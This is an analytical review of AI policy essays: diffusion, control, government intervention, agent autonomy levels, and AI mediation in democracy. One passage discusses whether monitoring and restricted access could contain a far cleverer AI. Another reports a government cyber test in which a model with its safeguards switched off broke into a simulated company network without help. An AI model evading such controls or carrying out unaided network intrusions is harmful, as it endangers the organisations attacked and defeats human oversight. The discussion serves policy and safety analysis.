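The most detailed criticism came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer who worked on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon learns to improve itself and far surpasses people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users and missed everyone else. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions, even though hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor. He also thinks AI companies, politicians' staff and the armed forces matter much more than the average user. A White House aide could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session, which would barely show up in a survey of working hours.

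In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. This is a fair correction to the headline numbers, but it doesn't address the example of the aide and the tariffs, which is more troubling for anybody interested in democracy.

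Alexander's deeper disagreement is about self-improvement. He expects AI to speed up AI research within two to ten years until the resulting systems can do what Narayanan and Kapoor think impossible. He sees no reason to think human performance is close to the limit in forecasting or persuasion, two areas where they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people. They reply that he has misread them. They argue that people improve too, because they use the same tools, and that a better design does not remove obstacles outside AI systems, such as regulation and the need to experiment in the real world. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

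This leads to the dispute over control. Alexander agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is near the human level. He thinks they would work against something much cleverer about as well as a good password works against a hostile intelligence agency. Spy agencies have strong computer security and still worry about whose side their employees are on. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment isn't particularly hard. Discussing audits can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what kind of AI the audits would have to restrain.

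Alexander's argument about uncertainty is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Alexander recalls that people dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. He also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the erosion of social trust, which nobody can model precisely either. They declined to answer him point by point, and this objection still needs an answer. It weakens their reasoning more than their policies, because Alexander supports many of the same measures, including transparency rules and incident reports, and estimates that the two camps are about 75% allies.

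Others object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. A factory owner in 1900 knew what an electric motor would do, whereas developers regularly discover what a model can do after training it. In 2026, these late discoveries became the centre of a dispute about government power.

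### How far should a government go?

The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the pair's essay a year after it appeared, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. He thought AI's unforeseen abilities, especially in hacking and biology, could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling dangerous products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Glenn Bass gave feedback on a draft of the essay, which does not mean she agreed with it.

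They describe extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree, with three features. It tends to restrict an activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen. It limits the freedom of those who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. A licensing law for powerful models would have the first two even if Congress passed it after long debate, and an executive order to the same effect would have all three.

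Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspections and decades of diplomacy, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the basic techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. To keep AI capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would end up deciding what people may build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

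They don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Their position is closer to Alexander's than the rhetoric suggests, since he would regulate the big companies and seek treaties between states rather than ban open-source AI while leaving those companies alone. But he doubts that spreading AI more widely makes a society better at responding to emergencies, and asks whether a government could impose sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks or through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

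Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new system without first having to train staff, sign contracts and satisfy regulators, as a hospital must. The slow diffusion that supports their forecast about jobs therefore offers no protection against misuse. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether governments pay for resilience.

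### The evidence from cyberattack

The project's organisers feared that AI would favour attackers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it tends to favour defenders. Software that finds security weaknesses faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders learned to use it well. But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the transition may be rough, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

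The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the hardest test of this so far, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, in December 2026. Its researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and reviewed its security, without deliberately adding a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

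Only that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an earlier, easier test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that rate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

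Thesis9 lists three reasons for caution about Zero Energy. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter for the commercial product but much less for an open-weight model, whose users can remove its safeguards. The lack of a security team is a serious caveat for a bank but a smaller one for a rural school, which may have nobody watching its network either.

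The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure for a newer model. The gap in general ability can be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. If the lag in hacking holds, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. It may not hold, since the British researchers warn that their figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps.

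These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against nonproliferation. A restriction that exempts open-weight models delays proliferation by months. Covering those models would require China's cooperation, since several of the best are developed there.

The same numbers are a problem for resilience. A hospital could spend $50 to run the attack on itself and find the vulnerability before an attacker does. But fixing it may mean replacing old equipment, testing the repair and finding money for both, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of organisational change takes years. Their theory of diffusion therefore predicts that defenders will be slow. They also describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and blame decades of accumulated procedure and veto points.

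A few months' delay is therefore more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay sometimes implies. Developers could give hospitals, utilities and software makers early access to a powerful model and hold back the general release. Narayanan and Kapoor's standards would permit this, particularly if the companies agreed to it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Many of the most exposed organisations can't afford to improve theirs much unless somebody else pays.

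## Essays on AI agents, deliberation and democratic power

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI systems without having to approve every action. Anyone who builds such an agent has to decide what it does alone and when it stops to ask. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agent designs into five levels in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents".

### Five levels of autonomy

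They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user. Their example is a research report, but the levels apply equally well to politics, such as when a resident wants her state legislator to save a rural bus route.

At level 1 she is the operator. She decides what to look up and what to argue, and the agent helps when she asks, perhaps by summarising a transport report or tightening a paragraph. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent proposes a plan, and she changes it so that the agent collects passenger numbers while she writes about her mother's trips to hospital. They share a document, and she can take over any part of the agent's work. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent writes the letter, but asks which arguments matter most to her and whether it may mention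 her mother. She can request changes, but may not be able to edit the draft herself.

At level 4, where she is an approver, the agent chooses the arguments, writes the letter and fills in the legislator's contact form, then waits for her permission to send it. At level 5, where she is an observer, the agent sends the letter, answers the reply and perhaps writes to the transport committee as well. She can only read a log of its actions or switch it off.

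Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because one model with one set of tools could run all five versions. A developer can make a strong model check with its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A regulator worried about an agent could therefore restrict its tools, require more approvals, or both.

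In June 2025 they put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, the coding agent Devin at level 4, and only research systems at level 5. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents organisations build for themselves, adopts their scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which a government institute, a non-profit or a company could issue. A developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The certifier would run private tests and then state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who later gave the letter-writing agent access to a bank account would have to renew the certificate.

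The tests are the weak point because they make an agent's autonomy level depend partly on its capability, which was meant to be separate. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it reached a chosen success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks alone is at level 5 if the pass mark is 75%, but lower if it is 90%. A better model could also raise the agent's level even if nobody had changed the rules about when it asks for help.

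Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, which creates a further difficulty for politics. A lobbying firm could have one agent write ten thousand letters and a second approve them, and the first agent would still count as level 4. Human approval may not mean much either. Feng and colleagues share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about careless approvals, and they point out that an agent one click away from acting may be about as risky as one that needs no click. A certificate would be more useful to a legislator if it recorded whether the approver was a person.

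### Help for citizens, and control over them

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, consider what happens when agents like these are everywhere. They assume agents that match competent or expert people at a wide range of computer tasks but do not choose their own jobs. Such an agent could run the bus campaign if the resident asked, but it would not decide by itself that the route needed saving. They look for features of agents that make particular benefits or harms more likely, and do not forecast the overall effect on democracy.

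Among the potential benefits, Lazar and Cuéllar describe "cognitive prosthetics", agents that help people act on their considered aims. Such an agent could choose posts from several social networks to suit its user's interests instead of the platforms'. Other agents could act as shields against surveillance, cyberattack and manipulation, or as advocates. An advocate might help a civic group consult millions of members, or advise a person whom a rich opponent is trying to silence with lawsuits, though they concede in a footnote that agents could also file such lawsuits.

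The same abilities would serve a police state. Existing software can transcribe a call or recognise a face, but an agent could search many such records, pick out a dissident and start acting against that person. Agents could also remove a check inside the government. A president's orders now pass through people who may object, delay or resign, whereas developers build agents to carry out instructions. Protest movements, which Chenoweth already describes as failing, would face even worse odds, since software that ran the security forces would never defect.

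Lazar and Cuéllar think AI companions could succeed where targeted advertising has mostly failed, because people are more readily persuaded by those they trust than by strangers. Somebody could buy the company behind a popular companion and quietly use the affection its users have developed over years for political ends. The evidence so far shows that people become attached to companions, but it doesn't show that companions can change their political views, and an experiment that tried to radicalise volunteers would be grossly unethical.

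Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in their essay for the project, argue that the usual tests would miss such harms, because grading one answer to one prompt reveals little about overreliance or manipulation that builds up over months. They want evaluations that follow repeated interaction and measure its effects on the person. This is sensible, but such studies are slow, and a company may replace the model before one ends.

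Lazar and Cuéllar also expect agents to enrich their makers. US wages and salaries come to over $12.5 trillion a year, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. They argue that agents could easily double or triple that revenue by doing work that people now do. If the added revenue all came from American wages, doubling it would take about a sixth of them, and agents would have to replace more than a sixth of the work because employers would want a discount. The forecast also fits poorly with their hope that competition will make capable agents cheap for everyone, because agents that cost almost nothing would be good for citizens but would not earn their makers trillions.

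Rachel Kim and colleagues suggest tracking such shifts with an AI Power Disparity Index, which would combine several measures of how much power different actors have to shape AI. A regulator could use it to notice concentration of power early. But a chipmaker and the owner of a popular assistant have different kinds of power, so the ranking would depend heavily on how each kind was weighted.

Lazar and Cuéllar mostly recommend political and legal changes rather than software. They want democracies first to strengthen courts, parliaments, parties, public-service media and civic associations. They would also immediately tighten limits on surveillance and require companies that make AI companions to prove that their products neither manipulate users nor harm them psychologically. They reject the assumption that people may delegate to an AI agent any task they could lawfully delegate to a person,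 because agents are faster, never tire and can act together in huge numbers.

Lazar and Cuéllar would keep some tasks for citizens. An agent that speaks for an excluded minority is a poor substitute for including the minority's members, and people who argue with their neighbours may come to care about more than their own interests. Collective decisions also need procedures simple enough for the losers to see how they lost. Delegation can weaken participation even in a small matter like the letter to the legislator. Lazar and Cuéllar note that people can show their commitment by going to some trouble to take part, and a level 5 letter shows almost no commitment.

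Glenn Bass commented on drafts of both this essay and Feng and colleagues'.

### An experiment in AI mediation

Lazar and Cuéllar accept that AI may help people find common ground. Google DeepMind has built such a system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a possible answer to a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Democracies usually have to give up one of three goals, broad participation, equal influence or careful discussion, to get the other two. A national vote is broad and equal but requires no discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses issues carefully but has few members.

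In the experiment, people in groups of up to five each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, such as 32. A second model, which the researchers had trained on participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system combined these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner, ranked revised versions, and chose between the original winner and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes, and members never spoke to one another.

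The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the machine, but not after discussion without a mediator. The researchers got similar results from a sample that reflected the UK's demographics.

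A 56% preference is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The machine's speed is more impressive, since it wrote in seconds what took a person several minutes. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and after the criticisms it gave the minority more than its share. That may be good or bad, depending on whether the minority is defending its rights or just holding out.

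Tessler and colleagues work for the company that built the machine, but they acknowledge its limits. Nothing depended on the outcome, so participants had little reason to lie. In a real dispute over a budget, an activist might exaggerate to sway the statement. The second model may also misjudge people who write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then count votes they would not have cast.

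The machine's main appeal is its possible use with large groups, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well that would work. For a town of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the clusters. This is still a proposal, and even a single table would be twice the size of the largest groups in the experiment. Repeated summarising could also leave out widely shared views. If 100 residents shared an objection but sat one to a table, the machine might drop it at each table as a single person's complaint, and an objection held by a tenth of the town would never reach the second round.

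More computing power will not remove every bottleneck in deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save participants time, but they would miss the arguments that might have changed their minds.

### Deliberation or organised publics?

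*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Farrell and Han raise the more basic objection that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation and on sortition, the random selection of citizens to represent everyone else. They think both approaches treat politics as a search for the best answer by people who can set their interests aside.

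Farrell and Han argue that people take part in real politics as members of groups that want something. The losers of an election accept defeat because they expect to bargain with the winners and perhaps beat them next time. A group of strangers that meets once and dissolves gives no one reason to expect this. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they put lasting publics at the centre of democracy. A public forms when people recognise that they share a problem and act together to solve it, and its members' interests change as they work together.

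Farrell and Han's best example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, white rural workers, churches and 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some others supported the ruling. ISAIAH survived, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Farrell and Han credit years of practice in negotiation, including four-hour meetings of organisers every other Monday.

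A 15-minute exercise seems unlikely to produce that kind of loyalty. But ISAIAH is a single success, described largely by its former director, and Farrell and Han admit that most such groups do not work like this. Lasting publics can also be dangerous, and they note that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Their evidence against deliberation is also thin, since they rely mainly on President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France, which they say appear to have failed.

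Both sides draw on the long debate over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, in which doctors, patients and donor families eventually agreed on a new formula. Tessler and colleagues admire the result and say its only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who put it at a decade, think people reached a compromise partly because they kept having to deal with one another. Both are probably partly right, since opponents must have needed some of that time to learn to trust each other, and some must have gone to paperwork and waiting for meetings. Patients who died in the meantime would have had good reason to want a machine that could reduce the paperwork and waiting.

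The deliberative view better explains how strangers who disagree can settle on a text, while Farrell and Han's better explains why people stand by an agreement once it starts to hurt them. A fair test would therefore have to continue well after the vote. A city could use AI mediation for some real disputes and ordinary negotiation for others, then ask the losers a year later whether they still accepted the result. Farrell and Han's objection would be much weaker if the losers accepted mediated agreements as often as negotiated ones, and much stronger if the mediated agreements failed at the first difficulty.

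The two approaches could also work together. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and think it might help an organised group find its common purposes. They are more worried about microtargeting, in which a campaign uses AI to send each kind of voter a different appeal. The campaign may win votes cheaply this way, but its supporters have never had to compromise with one another.

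### Language models as social technology

Farrell returned to the subject with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people coordinate by simplifying a world too complex for anyone to grasp. A price leaves out almost everything about how a product was made, and a census form records only a few facts about a person's life. A language model simplifies an enormous body of text in a similar way.

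Every simplification loses information, and the loss usually harms some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so buyers could trade without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how.

The argument applies to the resident's letter. If a legislator's office received ten thousand letters about the bus route and asked a language model to summarise them, the model would probably report the common complaints well. But it might leave out the one letter explaining that the last bus is the only way home from a dialysis clinic, because statistical models do worst with rare cases. The Habermas Machine could have the same weakness when it handles thousands of opinions instead of five.

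Farrell and Shalizi also call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Whether this contradicts the essays about agents depends largely on the word "self-motivated". Lazar and Cuéllar agree that a language model alone is not an agent. They use "agent" to mean the larger system that pursues a goal, and somebody else can supply the goal.

By that definition, agents already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no desires of its own to break into the Zero Energy test network. By Feng and colleagues' test, its unaided success would put it at level 5 for this task. Farrell and Shalizi may still be right that the model has no interests, but that does not protect the network's owner. Their comparison of models with markets explains whose knowledge a model condenses and who loses by it, but is much less useful for predicting what a system will do in the next five hours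 with access to a computer.

They are more convincing about government. A break-in has a clear end point, so an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. But officials often have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale, such as helping the unemployed today and stimulating the economy for the future. Better optimisation cannot settle such a choice, because somebody must first decide what to optimise.

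For this reason Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will give rulers the perfectly obedient bureaucracy that Lazar and Cuéllar fear. Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated the statistics by which Beijing judges them. If Beijing used a language model to judge them instead, they could manipulate the documents the model read. Farrell and Shalizi are tentative about this prediction, and it is less reassuring about soldiers than about clerks, because dispersing a crowd for a ruler requires only obedience, not a subtle balance of goals.

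The Pentagon may provide an early test of the argument about clerks. According to Farrell and Shalizi, its undersecretary for research and engineering wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If staff soon learn which phrases get a proposal past the agents, their superiors will have gained less control than they expected.
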